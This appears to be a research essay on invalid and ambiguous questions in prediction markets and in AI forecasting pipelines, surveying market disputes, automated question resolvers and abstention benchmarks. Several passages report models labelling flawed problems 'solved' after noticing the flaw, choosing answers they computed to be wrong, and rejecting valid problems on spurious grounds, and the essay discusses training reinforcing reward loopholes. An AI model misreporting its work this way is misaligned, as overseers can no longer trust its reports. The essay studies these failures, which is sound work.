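Kliemann treats the Invalid token as a way to carry out a rollback. Suppose Alice spends $5 on outcome A. The system first gives her five complete sets, including five Invalid tokens, and then swaps her tokens in the other valid outcomes for more of A. If she keeps the Invalid tokens and the market is invalid, they pay back the $5 she spent. If she sells them, she gives up her refund in return for a slightly larger bet. A cancellation rule is therefore a special case of the Invalid token in which nobody can sell it.

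Invalid tokens cause problems for an automated market maker, a program that trades every token from a shared pool of money. If the program starts with Invalid at 10 cents and the real risk is 1%, the first traders will sell it Invalid tokens at a profit, and the people who funded the pool will lose money. The starting price therefore has to be very low, but the pool must then hold far more Invalid tokens than any other kind, which ties up its funders' money. Every buyer also has to decide whether to keep their Invalid tokens as insurance or sell them, which most people would rather not do when they only want to bet on a basketball game.

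Keeping the token out of the pool causes a different problem. If A rises and Alice wants to take her profit, she has to exchange complete sets for dollars, and each set includes an Invalid token. She has only five, so she can recover her $5 but must wait for the resolution to collect the rest. Kliemann notes that this is logically unavoidable, because everyone can get their money back after an invalid ruling only if nobody has already left with winnings. Bob's 20 ETH created the same problem for Augur.

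Zeitgeist chose the payout vector because it was simple to build, although Kliemann concedes that some traders will nearly always gain and others lose. The note suggests either equal payouts or payouts based on the market's initial odds. This choice strongly affects the Augur trick. If the unemployment market opened at 5% and an invalid ruling paid Yes holders 5 cents, a Yes share would be worth 4 cents + 20% × 5 cents, or 5 cents. That equals the conditional forecast, so there would be none of the gap that equal payouts create.

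Initial odds protect traders only if those odds are sensible and nobody with a stake in the market sets them. They also go out of date. If news raised the conditional probability of high unemployment to 60%, a payout of 5 cents would be far too low, and holders of No would have reason to argue that the question was flawed. Kliemann considered letting the resolver choose the payouts at the end, but expected that to cause massive problems in disputes.

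### Refunds on Manifold

Manifold, where people mostly bet with play money, reverses all the trades in a market that resolves N/A. It can do this because, unlike Augur, it controls every account. In the example with Bob, Manifold would take back his profit and return everyone's stake.

*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that refunding every trade is often not neutral. Bob correctly predicted that the price of No would rise, bought at 30 and sold at 50. He had no shares left when somebody found the fault in the question, but the refund still took back his profit. The post reports that people are invariably surprised when this happens. The theory of cancellation describes a forecaster who makes one forecast and waits for the answer, whereas a trader who profits from price changes has already earned the money that a refund takes away.

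Refunds also make it riskier to bet across two markets. Suppose one site prices an event at 70% and another prices it at 80%. A trader can buy Yes on the first for 70 cents and No on the second for 20 cents, and collect $1 whether or not the event happens. If the second site cancels its market, the trader gets 20 cents back and is left with only the 70-cent bet on Yes. One commenter on the post complains that N/A makes it much harder to write programs that do this kind of trading. Such programs help keep prices consistent between markets, so making them harder to write affects more people than their owners.

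Another commenter describes a subtler version of the alien bet. Unlike the Augur scam, it doesn't require the trader to write a bad question. The trader notices an ambiguity in an existing question, doesn't mention it, and bets on whichever reading pays more. The trader keeps the winnings if the creator rules for that reading, and otherwise demands N/A and gets a refund.

The post's rule of thumb is that N/A may be the fairest result if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise however events turned out. This is the selective-scoring formula's condition that w₁ and w₀ be equal. A commenter describes a market on the 2024 US presidential election where they weren't equal. Joe Biden withdrew, the market's format didn't allow anyone to add Kamala Harris, and moderators decided to resolve it N/A only if Harris won. If Trump and Harris each had about a 49.5% chance and everyone else had 1% combined,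 the right price for Trump was 49.5 / 50.5, or about 98%. Moderators changed the title to explain the rule, since the price would otherwise have looked absurd.

The post also considers paying out at the market's own final price. Its example is a market on whether the market's creator would be happy with a virtual reality headset, which the creator will buy only if the market price is high enough. If a low price makes the market resolve N/A, anyone who thinks the headset is bad has no reason to sell, because they lose if they are wrong and get only a refund if they are right. Resolving to the final price gives them a reason to sell, but it also lets a rich trader push the price to 1%, prevent the purchase and collect on a forecast that nobody will test. The author doubts that people would often risk this, because the creator might buy the headset anyway.

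### Disputes that had to end in an answer

On Polymarket, where people bet with real money, several disputes have ended with a forced Yes or No. One concerned the Venezuelan presidential election of July 28, 2024. Under the rules, the primary source was official information from Venezuela, but a consensus of credible reporting would also suffice. The government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that Edmundo González had won.

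*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, tracks the market after the vote. Maduro's price was 84% at one point, 75% on August 2 and 57% on August 5. On August 6, with $6.15 million bet, the market resolved for González. Metaculus resolved its own question, which referred to the official results or other credible sources, for Maduro. According to the post, Maduro was the right resolution under both sets of rules.

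A forecaster who was certain about how Venezuelans had voted could therefore have been right on one site and wrong on the other. Traders on Polymarket were mostly forecasting the ruling. The price there moved by 27 points in about a week, and the author doubted that anyone seriously believed Maduro had legitimately won.

In 2026, traders disputed the result of a Polymarket market on a bitcoin sale by Strategy, a company with a large bitcoin reserve. Holders of the UMA token, who vote on disputed Polymarket results, upheld No. The ruling followed a note Polymarket had added to the rules. In The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market*, one trader argues that the date of the sale should count, not the date of its disclosure. Another claimed to have lost $500,000 after the market stayed open on June 1. In The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome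 on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, the trader who claimed the loss says the note left voters no choice, even if they found the outcome ridiculous.

The first trader had paid about $35,000 for 49,696 Yes shares, or 70 cents each. Other rules would have treated that position very differently:

| Ruling | Payout | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $49,696 | +$14,700 |
| Invalid, with a refund | $35,000 | $0 |
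| Invalid, with a 50/50 payout | $24,848 | −$10,150 |
| No | $0 | −$35,000 |

Someone who paid 30 cents for the same shares would prefer a 50/50 payout to a refund, because they would profit by 20 cents a share. The rule for invalid markets therefore affects who will campaign for an invalid ruling. Everyone who expects to lose wants that ruling if it brings a refund, but if it brings a 50/50 payout, the people who want it most are those who bought a losing outcome cheaply, as Augur's scammer did.

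### Do prices include the risk of a dispute?

The Venezuela case shows that traders respond to a dispute once they can see it. It is less clear whether they allow for the risk of one beforehand, and the LessWrong post led to an argument about whether they need to.

One commenter thought it would be fine if 5% of markets ended in dispute, because traders can price in the uncertainty. The commenter added that someone who bets on thousands of markets will gain from about half the odd rulings, so the effects should mostly cancel out. The post's author replied by comparing such a market to a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. Traders would find a price for it, but when the price fell, nobody could tell whether Google was in trouble or its chief executive was losing hair.

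The 14-cent price on the unemployment question has the same problem. Pricing the risk correctly protects the traders, but readers can't tell from the price whether those traders feared a shutdown or expected higher unemployment.

The argument that odd rulings cancel out also holds only if they fall at random. They didn't on Augur, where the creator knew about the fault and the buyers didn't. A newcomer who bought what looked like bargains in a thousand such markets would have lost repeatedly. The post's author adds that ambiguity is most likely on controversial events, where people most need a source they can trust.

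Nobody in the discussion had measured how often disputes occur. One participant guessed that Polymarket had three to ten ambiguous resolutions a year among more than a thousand markets, or 0.3% to 1%. Another guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift their forecast by more than ten percentage points. The estimates differ partly because the participants were counting different things. A question can be ambiguous and still resolve without complaint, and a site that forces an answer will record few invalid questions however bad its wording is. The higher annulment rates in Metaculus' AI tournaments therefore don't mean its questions are worse than Polymarket's.

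A cleaner test would compare markets on the same event that differ in their rules. Manifold's main market on the Venezuelan election would resolve to whoever the national electoral council declared the winner. If real-money traders had been able to bet on both that wording and Polymarket's before the vote, the gap between the prices would have shown how likely they thought the two rules were to give different answers. Researchers could look for similar pairs on large exchanges. They would have to allow for fees and the cost of locking up money, since either could create a gap of a few cents even if traders expected no dispute.

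### From traders to models

The person behind Augur's flawed markets could write the question, choose its expiry date and trade on it. A model that answers a fixed list of questions cannot write them or choose their expiry dates. The most it can do under an equal payout is move its forecast towards 50% when a question looks like it may be invalid. This is a correct response to the rule and harms nobody who knows about it. The model would have an incentive to write bad questions only if a developer also rewarded it for writing questions.

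Traders also learn differently from models in training. Augur's scammer could read the white paper, see that hopeless shares would pay a third of an ETH in an invalid market, and plan the whole scheme before risking any money. A model tries things, and training reinforces the ones that score well. The model may never learn to use the loophole if none of its attempts touches it, but if a few do by accident, training can reinforce them without the model having any plan to cheat. The number of scammers on Augur and the time they took to appear don't show how often training would do this.

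These cases are also the ones that attracted attention, usually because a lot of money was involved. Nobody wrote an article about a flawed market that no one traded on, or about an author who made an honest mistake and lost the bond. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often people exploit invalid questions, let alone how often models do.

The payouts do carry over to AI forecasters, because a reward of 50 cents on a 5-cent stake is the same whoever collects it. Before training starts, a developer can write a few deliberately broken questions and calculate what the model would earn for each possible answer, including one that helps get the question annulled. Augur's developers had the formula for equal payouts in their white paper months before trading opened, and the same calculation on one market with a bad expiry date would have exposed the problem.

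## Automatic question writers and resolvers, and the invalid questions they miss

Training a forecasting model takes thousands of resolved questions, more than people can easily write and resolve by hand. Developers therefore use language models to write, check and resolve them. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained an open model on about 10,000 questions made this way. The model's average Baseline score on a set of Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. If an invalid question gets through such a pipeline, the model trains on it, possibly without anyone ever reading it.

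### From 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions

Mantic modelled its pipeline partly on one that Bosse and colleagues built at the company FutureSearch. The rate of invalid questions from that earlier pipeline has been measured. Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. An AI agent with web access read each one and proposed up to seven rough questions about the last months of 2025, and another agent added exact resolution criteria. This produced 14,073 draft questions.

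Separate agents then checked every draft. One rated its overall quality and another rated how unambiguous it was, both on a scale of "bad", "meh", "good" and "great". A third judged whether an AI agent would be able to resolve it. A draft passed only if it got "great" on both scales and "very certainly yes" from the third. After removing duplicates, Bosse and colleagues had 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts. The rejected drafts weren't necessarily invalid, since a rating of "good" for clarity was enough to reject one.

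Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions that had passed these strict checks. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

### What the resolver missed

In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question. When they disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled 5 (0.3%).

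An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. The expert would have annulled 3 of them, all because the required data was unavailable. The system had annulled 1 of those 3 and resolved the other 2 as Yes or No. It had also resolved 2 valid questions incorrectly, one as Yes and one as No.

From the 3 invalid questions in 100, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions are invalid, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. (The estimate is above 3% because they assume beforehand that every rate is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one valid and one invalid question to the sample, which gives 4 out of 102.)

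The resolver caught one in three of the invalid questions in the sample, but probably a smaller share of those in the full set. At a rate of 3.9%, the full set would contain almost 60 invalid questions. The resolver annulled 5, which is fewer than one in ten even if all 5 were invalid. The share it caught would be about 30% if the invalid rate were at the low end of the interval, and about 4% if it were at the high end.

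All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to the Gemini agents' tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allow the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road safety grants on its awards pages between October 15 and December 31. By January, the live page could no longer show what it had listed in December. Depending on the prompt, Opus either determined that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right period. Gemini checked the live page, found a "last updated" date inside the window, and resolved the question.

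In addition, Opus reviewed only the 131 questions on which the three Gemini agents disagreed. If all three made the same mistake, no other agent checked the question.

Using models from different companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* had three models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi, using the same search results. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was wrong too 77% of the time. A vote among the three, weighted by confidence, was right on 83% of questions. Letting them read each other's reasoning first reduced accuracy to 76%, because models that were confident but wrong led others to change right answers. None of these resolvers could annul a question, and a tied vote counted as No.

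### Is 3.9% better than people manage?

Bosse and colleagues present their 3.9% as an improvement on Metaculus' historical rate of roughly 8%. Their interval extends to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate, so the sample doesn't establish an improvement. If the true rate were 8%, a random sample of 100 questions would include 3 or fewer invalid ones about 4% of the time. The result is therefore encouraging, but the comparison has other problems.

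The FutureSearch questions all had to resolve within about three months, while some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which gives sources more time to disappear. The checkers also kept only questions that looked easy for an AI agent to resolve. A pipeline can have a low invalid rate because it writes careful questions or because it avoids awkward subjects. Metaculus' own rate also varies a lot between its bot tournaments, and the 3.5% from early 2025 is about the same as the FutureSearch estimate.

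A larger sample would at least narrow the interval. If the expert had checked 400 questions and found the same share invalid, the upper end would have fallen to about 5%. Checking that many would have taken around 87 hours.

### Why most news questions fail the check

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger pipeline that rejected far more of its questions. It used about 248,000 news articles to build a training set called OpenForesight. The questions call for a short answer instead of a probability of Yes. One asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. One model read each article and wrote three questions with answers, and a second model checked them.

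| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from articles | 744,963 |
| Judged valid | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Answer leaks removed | 150,500 |
| Numeric answers removed | 62,279 |
| Resolved after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

The checker rejected 60% of the questions as invalid, usually because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. The faults in the FutureSearch sample were different. Here, even a well-posed question fails if its answer appears only in some other newspaper. The 60% mostly measures how often the first model wrote a question that its article couldn't support, so it can't be compared with the 3.9% or 8%.

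The share of articles that yield a usable question also depends on which model writes the questions. For a separate validation set, Chandak and colleagues used a stronger model that cost about ten times as much. They got a usable question from 41% of articles, compared with 25% for the training set before they applied the date limit.

They also tested whether the filtering helps a model learn by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse, probably because many questions gave away their own answers and the model learned to look for these leaks. Training on 30,000 questions with only the leaks removed improved its forecasts. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them more, on both accuracy and the Brier score.

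That is good evidence that a small clean set can beat a large dirty one, but it doesn't isolate the harm from invalid questions. The full filter also picked the best question from each article and removed numeric answers, and the 10,000 questions all came from one magazine, *Forbes*. Measuring the effect of invalidity alone would require putting the rejected questions back and leaving everything else unchanged.

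Checkers can also reject many questions that resolve without trouble. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) collected over 500 resolved questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. They had a language model check that each question's title matched its details, that its criteria were clear, and that it was about real world events. Only 242 passed. Some of the rest were probably too personal or silly to count as world events, but we can learn little from a checker this strict about how many questions would have been annulled.

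### Faults that aren't in the text

A checker reads a question before the outcome is known, so it can catch only faults visible in the wording. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested how much the wording reveals on Polymarket, where users can dispute a proposed result. They found that 558 of 140,582 markets (0.4%) were disputed, which is near the low end of the guesses in the LessWrong discussion.

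In one test, four models were given the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, along with twelve worked examples, and asked which markets would end in a dispute. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The worst was right 40% of the time. Claude flagged about a third of the disputed markets and a fifth of the undisputed ones. At the real dispute rate of 0.4%, fewer than one in a hundred of the markets it flagged would be disputed.

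Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. That may be too strong, because many vague markets end without a dispute when the outcome happens to be obvious. In one of their own examples, the flaw was visible from the start. People traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025, and the rules left room to argue about what a suit was. This mattered only once he wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit. Some traders called the outfit a suit, others disagreed, and the token holders ruled No.

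The models did much better at predicting rulings. With web search, the best one matched the final result in 90% of 259 disputed markets. Predicting which side the voters will pick helps a resolver, but it is a different skill from noticing that neither side is right.

### Late answers and missing answers

Some pipelines discard questions after the event instead of before it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions about the following day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on April 18. Its system draws on 72 websites, puts 500 questions a day to the model, and looks up the answers the next evening. Over five days, it found no answer for an average of 35.65% of the questions and dropped those from training.

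This is not an invalid rate either. Some websites were slow to publish and some events had been postponed or cancelled, and the system can't tell these apart because it looks only once. Many of the answers were probably just late. FutureWorld also runs a public test with up to 50 questions a day, where it waits an extra day before looking up the answers. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) used five days of that test and had 216 questions left after removing every unresolved or invalid one. Five days give at most 250 questions, so at most 34 (14%) were removed. The test uses other types of question, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

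Han and colleagues regret the wasted computation, but leaving questions unscored when the system can't find an answer could also bias the model. Suppose a question asks whether two companies will announce a merger tomorrow. An announcement would be in the news within minutes, but if there is none, websites may never report that. If the system finds the answer for 90% of mergers that are announced and 60% of those that aren't, then by the selective-scoring formula, the best forecast for a merger with a 10% chance is 14%, so the model would learn to overestimate the chance of newsworthy events.

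### Training on the survivors

After all this filtering, a forecaster's training data may contain no questions that resolved as invalid. The standard description of the task doesn't allow for them either. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), defines a yes-or-no forecast as the probability of an outcome that is either 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues allow a third result, "None", but only for conditional questions whose condition fails.

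This filtering doesn't harm the Yes-or-No forecast as long as it removes questions for reasons unrelated to the answer. On the unemployment question, a model that trains only on published figures still learns the correct conditional forecast of 5%. Forecasters can also still improve a lot when their training questions are filtered. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a separate model resolve their questions and discarded any it couldn't resolve with high confidence. Training on 5,120 of the remaining questions improved their forecaster's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179.

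The model can't learn from such data that the agency might close. Adding a third box for Invalid wouldn't help by itself. The best entry on a set with no invalid questions is always 0%, so the model would learn to treat every question as certain to resolve.

Filtered test sets then hide the gap. For the OpenForesight test, Chandak and colleagues removed the 15% of questions that a model with web search couldn't answer. That probably cut some invalid questions and some whose answers were just hard to find. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* likewise removed the Kalshi market on the top AI model before its agent could bet on it. Both choices make the scores cleaner, but the scores don't measure how the forecaster would handle a user's badly worded question.

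Developers could train models on rejected questions instead of deleting them. FutureSearch has over 12,000 rejected drafts and OpenForesight has about 450,000. But the "invalid" label on these drafts records a checker's opinion, so a model trained on it would learn the checker's standards, including its rejection of questions that are merely "good". Questions that passed the checks and then failed to resolve would be better examples, because their labels come from what happened. FutureWorld could collect some by looking up its missing answers again a week later and keeping the questions whose events had been cancelled.

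### When the resolver guesses

An invalid question that the resolver fails to annul stays in the training data with a Yes or No attached. Take the unemployment question again, with its chances of 4% Yes, 76% No and 20% Invalid. The model learns to report 5% only if the resolver annuls every case in which the agency publishes nothing. If the resolver annuls only some of those cases, the result depends on what it does with the rest:

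| Labels on invalid questions that the resolver doesn't annul | Best report if it annuls a third | Best report if it annuls none |
|---|---|---|
| Always No | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Yes 29% of the time | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| Yes half the time | 11.4% | 14.0% |
| Always Yes | 18.6% | 24.0% |

The second row uses the share of all FutureSearch questions that resolved Yes. The first row may be more realistic for a missing figure, because a resolver that searches for an event and finds nothing will tend to resolve the question No. Bosse and colleagues saw this on a valid question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they didn't properly search the database that held the answer, and took the lack of results as a sign that nothing had happened.

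A resolver's lean towards No barely changes the forecast on the unemployment question, from 5% to 4.3%, but it matters a lot when a question is likely to be invalid. If the chances are 4% Yes, 16% No and 80% Invalid, the correct conditional forecast is 20%, but a model trained on this resolver's labels would learn to report 5.5%.

The resolver might also use a substitute, such as an estimate of unemployment from payroll records. This breaks the question's written rules, but the label then carries some information about the event.

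Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their resolver makes mistakes and describe the effect as noise. They point out that the model can't influence the resolver, which never sees the forecasts. That protects against a forecaster that argues for convenient rulings, but mistakes that lean towards No are more than noise, because a model can learn to predict them and lower its forecast whenever a source looks unreliable. A test set labelled by the same resolver would then reward those lower forecasts. Reassuringly, their model also improved on the Metaculus questions, which people had written.

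Even mistakes that favour neither yes nor no affect forecasts of unlikely events. If the resolver gives the wrong answer on 2% of valid questions, as in the FutureSearch sample, the best report for an event with a 5% chance rises to 6.8%. Wrong labels may do more harm in other kinds of training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that they damage training on mathematics problems, and reports that 8 of 20 supposedly wrong labels checked from an earlier study were right, so that study had used less noise than intended. However, a wrong label on a maths problem contradicts its one correct answer, whereas a forecaster already has to cope with unlikely events that happen, so a few wrong labels shift its probabilities without making the task incoherent.

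A resolver that annuls too few invalid questions does the most damage to a reward for predicting invalidity. If it annuls a third of them, the best entry for Invalid on the unemployment question falls from 20% to 6.7%. If it annuls fewer than one in ten, the best entry falls below 2%. Invalid examples also become very scarce, because at FutureSearch's annulment rate of 0.3%, it would take about 17,000 questions instead of 720 to produce the 58 in the earlier calculation.

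Sending doubtful questions to people would help if the models could tell which ones were doubtful. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes accepting the models' answer only when all three agree with high confidence. They did so on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those, which implies about 71% accuracy on the rest. But Kalshi had settled every question in the test as Yes or No, so the test doesn't show whether invalid questions would be flagged as doubtful. The FutureSearch results suggest that many wouldn't be, since Gemini agents that all accept the same bad snippet will agree with each other. A developer could instead have a model that annuls more readily, such as Opus, review every question, and have a person check a random sample to count the invalid questions it misses.

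## Tests of whether models reject questions with no valid answer

The resolvers in those pipelines often gave an answer where none existed. A forecasting model might do the same, even under a scoring rule that rewards it for reporting a bad question. Researchers have tested existing models on maths, engineering and general-knowledge questions with no valid answer. How often the models reject these questions depends heavily on which replies the prompt says they may give, and much less on the number of points at stake.

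### Removing the right option

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from ten-option maths questions in a standard test. The model could pick one of the nine remaining options or reply ABSTAIN. In the prompt, they told the model that it would score 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and that it should abstain if none of the choices was correct.

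Deleting an option doesn't always make a question invalid. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its options included 15:60 as well as the official answer, 1:04. Kim and Jung dropped 119 questions that had a second defensible option or a doubtful official answer, which left 1,118.

The nine models in the main test still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. Some of these choices could be ordinary mistakes, since a model that miscalculates may find its wrong result on the list. Kim and Jung therefore looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three attempts at the original version. GPT-5 chose an invalid option on 10.2% of these, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. In one case, GPT-5 mini correctly calculated that an infinite series sums to about 1.582, noted that the closest choice was 1.618, and picked it.

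These rates are probably too high for the best current models. Kim and Jung ran GPT-5 with little reasoning and tested none of the strongest models of late 2026. They also allowed abstention only when the right option was missing, so a model that always abstained would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't measure how many good questions a cautious model would reject.

The problem may be worse outside maths. On a set of 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose an invalid option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in maths. The two sets differ in other ways, but forecasting questions are more like the many-subject set because their answers usually depend on the meaning of words.

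### Why a bigger penalty hardly helped

Kim and Jung also varied the prompt for six of the models. These are the rates at which the models chose an invalid option on questions they had reliably solved:

| Model | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 1, without the sentence about no correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
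| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 15.2% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% |

Quadrupling the penalty made almost no difference, while one sentence cut the rate by between 33% and 71%.

The flat response to the penalty may be rational. By Chow's rule, a model should pick an option if its chance of being right is above 11% with a penalty of 0.5, 20% with a penalty of 1, and 33% with a penalty of 2. Changing the penalty among these values should therefore affect a model's choice only when that chance is between 11% and 33%. A model that is sure every option is wrong should abstain at all three penalties, and one that thinks the examiner will probably accept a particular option should pick it at all three.

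At least one reply looks like a guess about what the examiner, who acts as the resolver here, would accept. Kim and Jung had removed the correct answer, 3, from the options for a graph theory question. GPT-5 mini worked out 3, saw that it wasn't listed, and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6", which is the solution to a better-known problem. In an ordinary exam that would be a reasonable guess, because a typing error is more likely than a list with no right answer. The extra sentence may work because it makes a list with no right answer seem more likely.

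Kim and Jung also tried replacing that sentence with "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN." This was much less effective, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse with it (48.2%) than with the scores alone (41.1%). A model that has calculated the correct answer, 1.582, has no reason to be unsure of it, even when the list doesn't include it.

So a developer who wants a model to flag invalid questions probably needs to do more than state a reward for flags in the prompt. The prompt should also tell the model that the question may be invalid, which Metaculus' prompt for its own bots doesn't do. Training on a score, by contrast, changes the model whether or not the prompt mentions the score.

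### Models that ignore a stated threshold

Moon tested more directly whether models follow a scoring rule in the prompt. The rule gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. The main test used 12 versions of four open models, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 short factual questions, Moon varied the threshold and also whether the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

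| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A model that followed the rule would have abstained more at the higher threshold. Abstention started at 93%, so it had little room to rise, but it didn't rise without the line either. In four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 points.

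These models may not be able to tell how likely they are to be right, so Moon supplied the probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, gave a chance that it was correct, such as 70%, and asked whether to submit it. At 70%, the model should submit if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

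Larger models seem to do better, though still not well. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

Every question in Moon's test had an answer, so invalid questions did not cause the jump to 91%. If the line had included the option "this question is invalid" instead of "I abstain", a similar jump could have been mistaken for skill at finding faults in questions.

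Moon also tried having software, instead of the model, decide whether to answer. The software asked the model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and compared that probability with the threshold. With this method, 46% of questions were answered at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. This somewhat supports asking a forecaster for an invalidity probability and letting the organiser decide what to do with it. But the conversion to probabilities didn't always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia set and used it on another with a threshold of 75%, the results were worse than always abstaining. An organiser would probably have to fit it on forecasting questions, including some that turned out invalid.

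### Noticing a flaw and still reporting "solved"

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a copy with one change that made it physically impossible. In one impossible problem, the stated loads would lift the left end of a beam by 3.49 mm, but a given gauge reading showed that end moving down. Models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Because half the problems were valid, the test could also detect models that reject valid problems.

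Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. The model pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version and reported "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but software that read only the label would miss it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap, where reasoning models internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but don't abstain.

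A forecasting form that accepts only a probability of Yes has the same weakness, because it doesn't record any warning the model gives in its written reasoning.

In a second round, Yang and Wang replaced the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason:

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, with "cannot solve" | With "flawed" | Valid problems solved, with "cannot solve" | With "flawed" |
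|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

With the new label, the models found nearly every flaw, but three of the four solved fewer valid problems. The comparison with the old label is also less stable than it looks, because Opus 5's results varied between runs. In three earlier runs with the old label, it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 problems.

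Results for the open model gpt-oss-120b show why a test needs valid problems as well as impossible ones. The model rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems and 14 of their 30 valid counterparts. Its only stated reason each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. A developer who saw only the 10 correct rejections, without the model's reasons, could have credited it with finding ten flaws.

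Asking about validity separately avoided much of this trouble. In a follow-up, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) used beams loaded beyond collapse and disks spun beyond the speed at which they burst. When Opus 5 had to give a full solution, it accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs. When asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 valid ones. A forecasting form with a separate box for invalidity would similarly make the model consider validity separately, although Yang and Wang didn't test forecasts.

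One prompt in the follow-up offered 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve", with an instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident. With this prompt, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, with no false alarms. This seems to contradict Kim and Jung, but the prompt both changed the points and drew attention to declining, so either could explain the improvement. The same prompt led the smaller Haiku 5.5 to reject 16 of 20 valid beams.

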